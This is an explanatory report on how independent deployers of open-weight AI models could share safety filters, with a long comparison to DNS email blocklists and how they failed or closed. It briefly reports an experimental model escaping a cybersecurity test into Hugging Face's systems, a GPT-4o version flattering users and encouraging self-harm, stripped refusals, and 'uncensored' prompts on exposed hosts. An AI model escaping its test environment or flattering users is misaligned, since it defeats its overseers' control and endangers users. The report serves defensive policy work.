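# Sharing Safety Filters Among Independent Deployers of Open-Weight AI Models

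## Why open-weight models have no common safety filter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and use. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that weights are central to debates about openness because whoever has them can reuse or modify the model. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, considers the common label "open source" imprecise for such models, since developers usually keep back the training data and the code.

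Most people get open-weight models from a model hub, a website that stores them for download. The largest reported count of public model repositories is for the hub Hugging Face, where malspark, which checks model files for malware, scanned 3.27 million in November 2026 (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). A deployer is anyone who runs one of these models and offers it to users, from a start-up selling a chatbot to a hobbyist running a model on a gaming computer for personal use.

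### Refusals inside the model and filters outside it

A developer can build a safeguard into a model by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests. The finished model then declines many requests of that sort. These trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with every download. A safety filter is software outside the model that checks requests or outputs and allows, flags or blocks them. It often contains a safety classifier, a second model that scores text or images for one kind of harm, but a filter can also simply compare an address with a list.

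A filter placed before the model checks the user's request and can block it before the model processes it. Some requests look harmless until the answer appears, so many services also filter the model's output. A filter can also check the model's use of tools. Many models now run code, open files and call other programs, so the filter has to judge whether to allow actions such as deleting a folder or sending a message. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) in which it runs.

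Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove both its external filters and its trained refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to switch off. Removing trained refusals takes little expertise or money, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel), and thousands of model versions without them are already on Hugging Face. A shared safety filter can therefore help only deployers who want one. It might make their filtering much better, but it cannot stop a criminal who runs a model in private.

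### What the owner of a closed service can see

Customers can use a closed model only through a website, app or programming interface, so every request passes through computers the owner controls. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Downloaded models have no such filters, and nobody can revoke access to them. *Media Monitor* (2026) draws this contrast in its summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

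The owner of a closed model can also withdraw a version after releasing it. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

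The bigger advantage of a closed service is probably that its owner can see requests from all its customers. If an abuser tries the same trick from twenty accounts, the owner has a record of all twenty attempts, can work out the pattern, and can update one filter for everybody. If the abuser instead tries it on twenty deployers of an open-weight model, each deployer has a record of one odd request, and the model's developer has no record. Sharing among deployers is an attempt to recover some of that visibility.

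But many deployers chose an open-weight model so that no outsider could see their prompts. In its 2024 report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA counted it as a benefit that people can use them without sharing data with third parties. A scheme that collected everyone's prompts in one place would remove that benefit. This privacy also means that oversight depends on what deployers choose to disclose, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that malicious deployers will disclose nothing.

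Simply copying the closed services could also hinder legitimate security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A common filter with one fixed rule for everybody would have hindered the same investigation.

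### Who the deployers are

Nobody has a register of deployers, but *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes one part of them in detail. It was a joint project of SentinelLABS, a security research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. Vicens covered it for Reuters on January 29 in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. The researchers looked for Ollama, a free program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but users can open it to the whole internet with one change to its settings, and a great many had done so.

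Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. An observation means that a host answered a scan, so the counts measure availability, not how many people used the model. About 23,000 hosts (13%) were observed more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations, while another 36% were observed only once and together produced less than 1%. The steady core of 23,000 matters far more to a sharing scheme than the total number of hosts, because a host that appears only once is a poor candidate for membership.

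Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to trigger other software. This makes an exposed host more dangerous and text filters less useful. SentinelLABS gives the example of a stranger who asks a model with access to a company's files to "Summarize the project roadmap". A classifier would not flag this request because its wording is harmless. Requiring a login would do more than any classifier to prevent strangers from making such requests.

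At least 201 hosts, roughly one in 900, ran standard "uncensored" prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safeguards. This count is a minimum because the researchers could read only the prompts that hosts gave out, and a deployer can also run a model that has lost its refusals without writing such a prompt. Still, most of what the scan found looks more like carelessness than intent, which is mildly encouraging for voluntary schemes. But the deployers are hard to find. Between 16% and 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, could not be classified even by type of network, and SentinelLABS treats nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The true share of unreachable deployers is likely higher, because an address on a home connection identifies the internet provider but not the customer.

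The scattered hosts ran many of the same models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, each from a different large company, were the top three families whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days online. Nearly half of all hosts even used the same compression format. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility is spread across thousands of homes and server closets, while everyone depends on release decisions at a handful of laboratories. One flaw in a popular model could therefore expose a large part of the population at once. The concentration also helps with filtering, because a trick that works against one Llama host will probably work against many others, which makes one deployer's warning relevant to thousands of strangers.

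### What the scan leaves out, and newer counts

The scan covered only Ollama hosts open to the internet, so it missed copies of Ollama left on the default setting, deployers who used other software, and companies that serve open-weight models behind a login. Those companies may well handle most of the traffic. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Companies that sell such access generally have accounts they can suspend and logs they can check, unlike a person who has forgotten that a test server is still running. The scan therefore covered the deployers least likely to join a sharing scheme.

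Later counts vary so much that they are hard to read as a trend:

- On a single day in September 2025, the team behind Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. After they removed machines that looked like honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers, about 10,600 remained, and 1,500 of those answered a test prompt.
- In April 2026 a query on the search engine Shodan returned over 25,000 exposed servers, against 1,139 for the same query the previous September. insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, attributes some of the jump to better indexing by Shodan.
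- In May 2026 the security firm Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000, an estimate that NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, relays.
- On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports.

Much of the gap between 7,675 and 175,108 comes from differences in method. A 293-day scan counts every machine that appeared in that time, and may count one several times if its home connection changes address, while a one-day scan catches only what is switched on. The treatment of decoys also matters, since removing them halved the Censys figure. Censys also found that internet-exposed AI tools of all kinds rose by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*), so the Rapid7 number should not be read as a sign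 that the problem is shrinking. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a set of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an authentication gate.

### What deployers could share, and how to judge it

Deployers could share classifiers, blocklists or abuse signals, and these make quite different demands on the people involved.

A shared classifier is a file that each deployer downloads and runs on its own hardware, so no information about the deployer's users has to leave its systems.

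A blocklist is a shared list of identifiers, such as addresses, accounts or files, that subscribers may refuse. In the November scan, malspark found five models on Hugging Face that carried malware or instructions to fetch it. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. A blocklist could include fingerprints of those files, which are short codes computed from their content, so that a deployer's software would recognise a renamed copy. Whoever compiles a blocklist needs evidence, but a subscriber can use it without contributing anything.

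An abuse signal is a report that one operator sends to others about an account, a piece of content or a method of misuse. For example, an operator might report that an account has spent the week trying to get working malware out of its model. Such reports come closest to the information that the operator of a closed service has. They also describe what particular people have done, and they can be wrong.

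Four terms recur in judging all of this. Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that a filter catches. If it flags 80 of the 100, its recall is 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If it flags 99 of the other 9,900, the rate is 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. Here that is 80 out of 179, or about 45%.
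- **Capture** is control of a shared resource by a party that uses it for its own ends and not those of the members, as when a hosting company takes over a blocklist and adds its competitors' servers.

Precision depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same filter would flag 8 of them along with about 100 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to 7%. A deployer with mostly honest users should expect similarly low precision.

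### Why email and federated social media are useful comparisons

Operators of mail servers and Mastodon servers faced this problem before open-weight deployers did. Thousands of organisations run their own mail servers, and Mastodon is a social network made up of many separately owned servers that exchange posts. In both cases the operators are independent, many face the same spammers and harassers, and no central authority makes them adopt a particular filter. Some of their voluntary sharing arrangements have run long enough to show how such sharing works and how it fails.

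There is decent evidence that model deployers also have adversaries in common. Rapid7 found signs of access by strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied. On 3,091 servers, outsiders had left markers in the list of models, with labels such as "zzvitals-beacon". Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that nobody was checking. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. However, Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, and only about 6% of those addresses asked a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what the servers offered. Both findings show the same outsiders, or at least the same habits, appearing on many servers, but they are weaker evidence about misuse by a deployer's own registered users.

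The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, mail servers and Mastodon servers exchange messages, so an operator can punish a careless one by refusing its traffic, but model deployers exchange no traffic that they could refuse. Second, spam annoys the people who receive it, so a mail provider's own customers want a filter. Deployers have a similar interest in keeping hijackers out because, as SentinelLABS notes, the hijacked deployer pays for the electricity while the attacker gets the output. But when a paying customer uses a model to write a phishing email, the person harmed is somebody else's customer, and the deployer may never hear about it.

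## DNS blocklists for email: how they work and how much they catch

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet, such as 192.0.2.99) that had sent them spam. Other people wanted the list, so they distributed it as a feed for routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. Many network managers only wanted to block email and were not prepared to use such a feed. Rand and Vixie then put the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to find the address for a name like example.com. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), which specifies the format of the DNS version, recounts that this version soon overtook the feed and that other people set up rival lists in the same format.

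### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a mail server subscribes to a list at the domain bad.example.com, and a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to deliver a message.

1. The server reverses the four parts of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192. DNS names run from the specific to the general and addresses run the other way, so the reversal puts neighbouring addresses on the same branch of the directory.
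2. It appends the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It sends an ordinary DNS query for that name, as a browser does for a website.
4. If the address is not on the list, DNS has no record of the name and returns none. If the address is on the list, the answer is a number beginning with 127, usually 127.0.0.2.
5. The server can also fetch a text record in which the list's operator gives the reason for the entry. Servers often copy this text into the error message that goes back to the sender.

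Addresses beginning with 127 always refer to the computer that uses them, so a program that mistook the answer for a real address would contact only its own computer. The last part of the address can carry a code for the reason. If an operator uses 2 for open relays and 4 for machines with malware, an address with both problems gets 127.0.0.6, the sum of the two codes. Each operator picks its own codes, and no common convention defines what they mean.

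A list can also contain domain names. To check invalid.edu against the list doms.example.net, the server looks up invalid.edu.doms.example.net, without reversing the name as it would an IP address. Spam filters use such lists to check the links inside a message.

The operator sets an expiry time for each answer. Until then, the subscriber's DNS server keeps the answer and reuses it if the same machine connects again. Levine suggests several days for a list of home connections, which changes slowly, and a few minutes for a list of machines that are currently sending spam. A long expiry time saves queries, but some subscribers will keep blocking a sender after the operator has removed it from the list.

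DNS made blocklists easy to use and run. Mail servers already sent DNS queries, so a new subscriber only had to add the list's name to its settings, and caching reduced the load on the operator. Heavy users could copy the whole list to their own machines with standard DNS tools. A local copy also improves privacy, because subscribers otherwise usually send the operator a query for every incoming message. Levine notes that operators can estimate from their logs how much mail an address sends. An AI deployer who chose an open-weight model to keep outsiders away from its traffic would have good reason to prefer a local copy.

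Levine recommends that subscribers periodically check each list for two test addresses. The format requires every list of ordinary internet addresses to include 127.0.0.2 and exclude 127.0.0.1. If 127.0.0.2 is missing, the list has probably stopped working. If 127.0.0.1 is present, the list may be marking every address as listed, which can happen when an operator closes down.

### What gets an address onto a list

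Levine's document leaves the listing policy to each operator. Many operators use spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. *Shades of Grey*, by Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, explains that spammers collect these addresses when they scrape the web for victims. The operator lists any machine that sends mail to more than a set number of traps.

Operators also list open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages from anyone to anyone, and computers that malware has taken over. The owners may be innocent, but their machines send spam.

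A blocklist operator can list a whole range of dynamic addresses in advance, without evidence against any particular machine. Internet providers lend these addresses to home customers and later reassign them. Home computers normally send mail through the provider's server, so a direct connection from one to another mail server is suspicious in itself.

Some blocklist operators list a provider's entire network, including customers who have never sent spam, hoping that those customers will complain until the provider expels the spammers. Subscribers who use such a list only to reduce spam also help put pressure on the provider, perhaps without realising it.

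Operators can also use their subscribers' queries to find addresses worth investigating. *Using DNS query stream feedback to improve a DNSBL* describes one operator whose warning signs included that over 70% of the queries about an address came from foreign countries, and that the address was already on the SBL, a list run by Spamhaus. Using the SBL this way is a sensible shortcut, but it means that two lists can contain the same address without independent evidence.

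### The receiving server chooses the action

An entry on a DNS blocklist is a published opinion, and the operator of the receiving mail server decides whether to reject a message from a listed address, count the entry as one warning sign among several, or ignore it. Two subscribers can use the same entry in opposite ways. In Levine's example, a list contains one network's dynamic addresses. Other networks might refuse mail from those addresses, while the network's own outgoing mail server uses the list to recognise its customers and accept their mail.

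Many operators delegate more of this decision than they have to. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic directly. Levine warns that anyone who uses a list trusts whoever runs that list to manage part of their server.

The simplest way for a mail server to use several lists is to check them in turn and reject the connection at the first match, but the server then makes every mistake that any of its lists makes. The free spam filter SpamAssassin instead adds up points from many tests and by default treats a message as spam if the total exceeds 5. Suppose a match on list A is worth 3 points, a match on list B 2.5, and suspicious wording 1.5. A message from an address on list A alone gets 3 points and goes through. If its wording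 is suspicious too, it gets 4.5 and still goes through, but a message from an address on both lists gets 5.5 and counts as spam. Under these weights, no single list can block a message by itself, so a bad entry does much less damage.

### How much spam the lists caught

DNS blocklists differed widely in an early survey. In June 2004, SDSC's *Blacklists Compared* (2004) checked 26,795 addresses that had connected to mail servers against the known public lists. About 81% were on at least one list in a group that included most of these lists, while the largest single list contained 59%. Some of the addresses belonged to legitimate senders, so these figures don't measure the share of spam sources that the lists caught.

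For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006), Ramachandran and Feamster collected over 10 million messages in about 18 months at a domain with no legitimate email addresses, so everything it received was spam. They checked each sender against eight blocklists as the message arrived. Nearly 80% of the spam came from senders on at least one list, but even the most aggressive list covered only about half of the spam. The lists did worst against spammers who briefly announced routes to borrowed blocks of IP addresses, and half of those senders were on no list.

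About 85% of the addresses in that study sent the domain fewer than ten messages over the whole period. No single recipient could learn much about such a sender, and Ramachandran and Feamster concluded that blocking individual addresses might not help unless domains shared information. AI deployers face a similar problem when an abuser tries one trick on twenty of them.

A trap domain receives no legitimate mail, so it cannot be used to measure false positives. Sinha and colleagues therefore monitored real mail at a university network of over 7,000 machines for about ten days in June 2008. The network received 1,074,508 messages, roughly 80% of which were spam. They classified the messages with SpamAssassin, which they had first tested on four hand-sorted mailboxes. In that test, it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the legitimate mail and missed about 5% of the spam.

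They then checked the senders against four lists. NJABL made hardly any mistakes but caught under 2% of the spam. The other three were more useful, and the published overlaps between them make it possible to work out what different rules would have achieved:

| Rule | Spam caught | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| On Spamhaus | 64% | 0.6% |
| On SpamCop | 65% | 2.3% |
| On SORBS | 35% | 9.5% |
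| On at least one of the three | 79% | 9.5% to 12.4% |
| On at least two of the three | 64% | at most 2.9% |
| On all three | 21% | at most 0.6% |

The ranges and upper limits are calculated from the individual rates. The share of legitimate mail flagged by at least two lists is probably well below 2.9%, because the lists rarely flagged the same legitimate message. A server that required two matches would therefore have caught about as much spam as one that used SpamCop alone, without depending on any single operator. Adding SORBS to the other two lists raised recall by about 7 percentage points but flagged at least another 6.6% of the legitimate mail. The lists included six of Google's mail servers.

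These false-positive rates are fairly sensitive to SpamAssassin's threshold. When Sinha and colleagues raised it from 5 to 5.5, the recall figures barely changed, but the false-positive rate for Spamhaus rose from 0.6% to 4% because Spamhaus had listed the senders of many borderline messages.

Blocklists also have higher precision on email because so much of it is spam. At this university, about 94% of the messages that SORBS flagged were spam. For a deployer with 100 harmful requests in 10,000, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%. Even the Spamhaus rates would give only about 52%.

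The number of items blocked can also be a poor guide to the harm prevented. Chachra (2014) studied 40,000 domains that spammers had advertised for SpamIt, a programme that paid them for sales. Blocklists eventually included 88% of the domains, most of them within 48 hours, and those domains had earned only about $21 each before listing. But the 12% that were never listed earned about $1,900 each and brought in 62% of all the revenue. Listed domains also kept earning, because mail filters had moved the messages to spam folders, where customers who wanted the products looked for them. A deployer whose filter only flags an answer can likewise expect determined users to read it anyway.

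### What small overlap implies about coverage

If two lists share few entries, both are usually missing many spammers, and using them together still leaves large gaps. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next. If two independent lists each contain 1,000 spammers and have only 30 in common, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30, or about 33,000. Together the lists would cover about 6% of them.

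The estimate is accurate only if the lists are independent, and in the university data they were not. Spamhaus caught 64% of the spam and SpamCop 65%. If they had been independent, about 41% of the spam would have been caught by both, but the actual figure was 57%. The fish method would therefore have put the total amount of spam at less than three quarters of the true figure. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the operators' spam traps overlapped too much to reveal the remaining spammers. Large overlap is therefore weak evidence that the lists catch most spam, while small overlap is stronger evidence that they miss a lot, provided that they are meant to catch the same thing.

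*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined overlap on a much larger scale, using 47 feeds of suspicious addresses collected every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. These feeds are blocklists that cover other attacks as well as spam. In the spam, botnet, malware and exploit categories, over 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for machines that guess passwords and 73% for machines that scan the internet for weak points. Data from the same feeds in 2016 showed much the same pattern.

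Li and colleagues used a network telescope to estimate how many scanners the feeds missed. A network telescope is a large block of mostly unused addresses, so nearly all the traffic it receives is unsolicited. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scan feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Many of those scanners were tiny, but the feeds still contained only about 10% of those that probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day. Scan feeds overlapped more than feeds in any other category. The botnet and malware feeds overlapped far less and may well have covered even less of their targets, but there is no equivalent of the telescope to check them against.

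These results seem to conflict with the university study, in which three lists overlapped heavily, partly because the researchers counted different things. Sinha and colleagues counted messages, which gives more weight to machines that send a lot of spam, and those machines are likely to end up on several lists. Li and colleagues counted addresses, so a machine that appeared once mattered as much as one that sent spam all year. They also used different feeds, which were less specialised in mail. A subscriber should care mostly about the share of its own unwanted traffic that a list would stop, which can't be judged from the number of entries. *Block and Roll*, by Lloyd, Hernandez-Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob, offers metrics for evaluating lists.

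Newer studies of domain lists point the same way, although they looked at web traffic rather than mail. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (2024) checked 1.2 million domains with the filtered DNS services of Cisco, Quad9 and Cloudflare. Only 0.47% of the domains were blocked by at least one service, and only seven domains were blocked by all three. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared a week of real traffic from June 2025 with several free lists, and two of the lists had no matches in common. Neither study shows whether the lists miss threats or define them differently, but a subscriber would get very different protection depending on which list it picked.

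*A different cup of TI?*, a 2020 study of commercial threat feeds, found that two vendors' paid feeds also shared few entries. Those entries took a month on average to appear in the second vendor's feed. In 14 interviews, customers seemed to care less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time.

Lists of file fingerprints have the same gaps, which matters for deployers who want to share fingerprints of malicious models. Li and colleagues also studied eight such feeds. The largest added 944,257 fingerprints, and over 99.99% of those the researchers could compare were in no other feed. Fingerprints should produce fewer false positives than addresses, because a malicious file stays malicious while an address can change hands. Even so, a few entries matched ordinary software, including the Windows calculator, though these made up less than 1% of every feed.

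### Innocent users of listed addresses

The address feeds contained worse errors, including addresses that belonged to GitHub and Dropbox. A large company will probably notice and complain, but a household that shares an address with a spammer is in a weaker position. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a person who had to solve puzzles to prove they were human whenever they visited a website hosted by Cloudflare, because somebody else behind the same address was running a spam campaign.

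Ramanathan and colleagues followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020 to see how many listed addresses that several people share at once or that providers reassign from one customer to another. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and checked whether two or more replied from the same address. They found reassigned addresses in the records of RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices in people's homes. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address.

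The study detected up to 78 people behind one listed address, but only two in 68.5% of cases. Reassigned addresses stayed on a list for up to 44 days, but lists dropped 77.5% of them within two days. The true maximums could be higher, because the method counted only people using BitTorrent and the longer observation period lasted 44 days. Even two days is long for an address that changes hands daily, because the next customer inherits the block.

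Address blocklists made sense partly because, as Ramachandran and Feamster argued, a spammer can change the text of a message much more easily than the network it comes from. Spammers now change networks easily too, by using residential proxies, which route their traffic through other people's home connections. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) analysed 104,299 spam emails sent this way. Of the failed deliveries, 30% failed because the address was on a blocklist and 69% because a filter rejected the content. The spam also damaged the reputation of the internet providers whose customers' connections carried it.

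Ramanathan and colleagues think a network under a flood of malicious traffic should block all blocklisted addresses, including shared ones, and accept the collateral damage. For spam, they recommend greylisting, in which the server temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sender tries again later. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, so an innocent sender's message is delayed but not lost.

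## How DNS blocklists failed, closed and changed hands

A mail server can limit the harm from one wrong entry by requiring matches on two lists, or by delaying mail instead of rejecting it. Preparing for the failure of a whole list is harder. The operators of several popular blocklists ran out of money or patience, and thousands of mail servers kept querying the lists afterwards.

### MAPS: from volunteer reports to a paid service

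The list that Rand and Vixie started in 1997 became the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). MAPS also ran the Relay Spam Stopper, a list of open relays built from volunteers' reports. Anyone could use these lists for free until the summer of 2001. *MAPS disabling free access* (2001) reprints the 12 July notice in which MAPS announced that only subscribers would have access after 31 July. LinuxSecurity's *MAPS Subscription Policy Changes* (2001) gives economic conditions as one reason for the change.

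A university with 10,000 users would pay a modest $175 a year for access to MAPS, and commercial customers roughly ten times as much, according to Ercolessi (2001), in *Re: MAPS disabling free access*. Ownership caused more anger than price. *Starting a GPL'ed Blackhole Service to Replace MAPS* (2001) complains that MAPS took submissions people had given for free and then closed the database. It asks whether a planned replacement would use the GPL, a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse a work if they pass on the same freedom. Under such a licence, volunteers could have started a rival list from the existing data, but would still have had to pay for servers.

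MAPS also handled the cut-off badly. Jon Lewis (2003), in *Re: relays.osirusoft.com*, recalls that it extended the deadline after a public outcry, partly because it couldn't keep up with enquiries from people who wanted to pay. A week or more after the original date, it cut off free users without further warning. Their servers kept sending queries and waiting for answers, which delayed mail and put the machines under heavy load. A month's notice of the final date would have prevented much of this. In 2004 MAPS became part of Kelkea, which the security company Trend Micro bought in 2005.

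### ORBS: testing other people's servers

Alan Brown, who ran the Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS) in New Zealand, searched for open relays himself by connecting to mail servers without permission and trying to send test messages through them. Some administrators blocked the tests, complaining that they were repetitive and slowed their machines. Brown then listed servers he could not test, whether or not they were open relays. Two New Zealand internet providers, Xtra and Actrix, took him to court over their listings, and ORBS closed in 2001. By July, one user quoted by LinuxSecurity was calling ORBZ, a successor, "a pretty good replacement".

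ORBS subscribers thought they were blocking open relays, but some entries only meant that an administrator had refused a test. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471; Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), the main guide to running blocklists, has rules against both the way ORBS tested servers and the way it listed them. Under these rules, operators should not scan a server without a specific reason, such as spam received from it, or repeat automated scans more than once in 24 hours. A list described as containing only open relays must not include addresses for any other reason.

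### SORBS: two sales and a quiet closure

Michelle Sullivan founded the SORBS blocklist in Australia in 2001. GFI Software bought it in 2009, and Proofpoint, an email security company, bought it in 2011. Sullivan kept running it as a Proofpoint employee, according to Red Sky Alliance's *SORBS Shut Down*. Like some other blocklists, SORBS sometimes listed a provider's whole network to pressure the provider. Heise's *Blocked out* links the changes of ownership to wrongly blocked addresses and constant attacks by spammers.

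On 5 June 2024 Proofpoint shut SORBS down and emptied its 18 lists. It said only that it had considered the service's "sustainability", and it declined to recommend a replacement. HetrixTools (2024), a company that monitors blocklists for its customers, noticed a problem on 6 June and learned the cause two days later. In the meantime its system had marked some addresses as delisted when the whole list was gone. Lewis and Sergeant require a public warning well before a closure, preferably a month or more. If Proofpoint gave one, it did not reach HetrixTools.

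An empty list does not block legitimate mail, so its subscribers may never notice that it is empty. In the 2008 university data, a server that required matches on two of three lists caught 64% of the spam. If SORBS had been empty, the same rule would have required a match on both Spamhaus and SpamCop. The server would have caught only 57% and shown no error.

### How a closed list comes to block all mail

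Joe Jared ran the OsiruSoft service at relays.osirusoft.com, which distributed several blocklists. In August 2003 attackers flooded his servers with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. The lists shared a network with his business, and he had to get blocklist users off it as soon as possible, according to a later statement on OsiruSoft's website. On 26 August he set the service to report every address on the internet as listed.

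He probably did this with a single line, a DNS wildcard record, which is named with an asterisk and answers for every name without a record of its own. Jon Lewis, a system administrator who examined the answers at the time, concluded that Jared had added one returning 127.0.0.2, the usual code for a listed address. A mail server that looked up 99.2.0.192.relays.osirusoft.com, or the name for any other sender's address, therefore got a reply that the sender was listed. The answer came with a request to stop using the service. Each answer was valid for 24 hours, so a subscriber's DNS server could keep repeating it for a day even if Jared removed the wildcard.

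Servers that rejected mail on a single match now rejected everything. Scheidell (2003), in *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*, passed on a report from the news site Slashdot that the US Federal Trade Commission was among those affected. The message's title shows that at least one administrator first mistook the closure for a break-in. Jared thought people would ignore the problem if his servers simply stopped answering. But in May 2008, almost five years later, his website still carried a request for internet providers to stop using the list.

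The Abusive Hosts Blocking List (AHBL) ended the same way, but with much more warning. Its operator, Brielle Bruns, announced the closure in advance and posted a last notice on 26 December 2014, which *Reminder: AHBL is Shutting Down* (2014) reproduces. Bruns also published the addresses of machines that were still querying the list. Hooker found Vodafone and three other New Zealand networks among them and warned their administrators in *Wildcarding of AHBL public DNSbl lists on Jan 1st*. Bruns turned on the wildcard on 1 January 2015. In a notice that Dennis quotes in *Must remove dnsbl.ahbl.org from external spamlist*, Bruns said there were still too many queries to justify the resources needed to answer people who would not maintain their servers.

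Some of those people did not know they were subscribers. SpamAssassin's developers had removed AHBL from their filter, but three releases of the Ubuntu operating system still included versions that used it by default. Every message therefore gained 2 points, as Launchpad's *spamassassin is returning false positives by default* records. With the usual threshold of 5, a legitimate message that had scored 3.5 would now count as spam. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) points out that a wildcard is a poor way to get the attention of administrators who use scores, because most of their mail still gets through.

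A list can also start blocking everything after its operator has left. If the operator lets the domain expire, a new owner may set up a wildcard that sends every name to an advertising page. A real listing returns an address beginning with 127, but some mail software treats any answer as a listing, including the advertising page's address. An operator can also list the whole internet, by mistake or on purpose, while the service is still running. Lewis and Sergeant say this has happened, and that operators have also deleted every entry.

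Their shutdown procedure avoids a wildcard. After the warning period, the operator points the list's name servers to addresses reserved for documentation, which no real machine uses. Queries then get no reply, and the mail server gives up after a delay and lets the message through. The operator should also keep the domain registered indefinitely. The delays are meant to make administrators investigate, but MAPS's former users complained about such delays in 2001. Any method of closing a popular list will cause trouble if its subscribers never check it. Deployers who share AI filters could avoid some of these problems by putting an expiry date in each copy of a list, so that their software would ignore an abandoned copy and alert someone.

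### What RFC 6471 asks, and what it leaves open

The remaining rules mostly concern how operators treat the people they list:

- **Criteria.** Operators should publish the reasons for adding and removing entries, and must follow them. They must also disclose whether they list addresses beyond those for which they have evidence.
- **Evidence.** They should keep a record of why they made each listing. They can withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of a spam trap.
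- **Expiry.** Listings should be temporary unless the reason for them continues. In the authors' experience, some automated lists make more errors as the last sign of abuse gets older.
- **Appeals.** Operators should offer a private way to request removal, reply within two days and must reply within seven. They must not use their own blocklist to reject these requests.
- **Errors.** If a fault produces bad entries, operators should be ready to delete even slightly doubtful ones in bulk and tell subscribers.

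Lewis and Sergeant recommend that lists that detect new spam quickly remove senders automatically on request, with no questions asked. If a sender is still spamming, the system will soon list it again. Automatic removal also settles many disputes early. This policy would suit a list of compromised model servers better than a list of people who had asked for malware once, since the same person might not reappear for months.

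RFC 6471 says little about fairness. It lets operators choose any criteria, and even accepts "spite listings" of people who have insulted the operator, as long as the operator discloses the practice. It is also voluntary, since it represents the consensus of a research group and is not an internet standard. Lewis and Sergeant knew of more than 700 public lists when they wrote it. They told operators never to list the entire internet, but Bruns did so three years later when he turned on AHBL's wildcard.

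### Paying for faster removal

UCEPROTECT removes an address for free after seven days without new abuse, and charges for faster removal. It defends the fee by saying that nobody has to pay, because the entry expires anyway once the spam stops. The fee also helps fund a service that subscribers can use for free.

Lewis and Sergeant say that operators must not charge for removal or for "faster handling", and they recommend against using lists that do. They compare the practice to a protection racket and think that even unfounded accusations of extortion damage blocklists in general. They do not object to charging subscribers. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) opened with their advice on removal fees.

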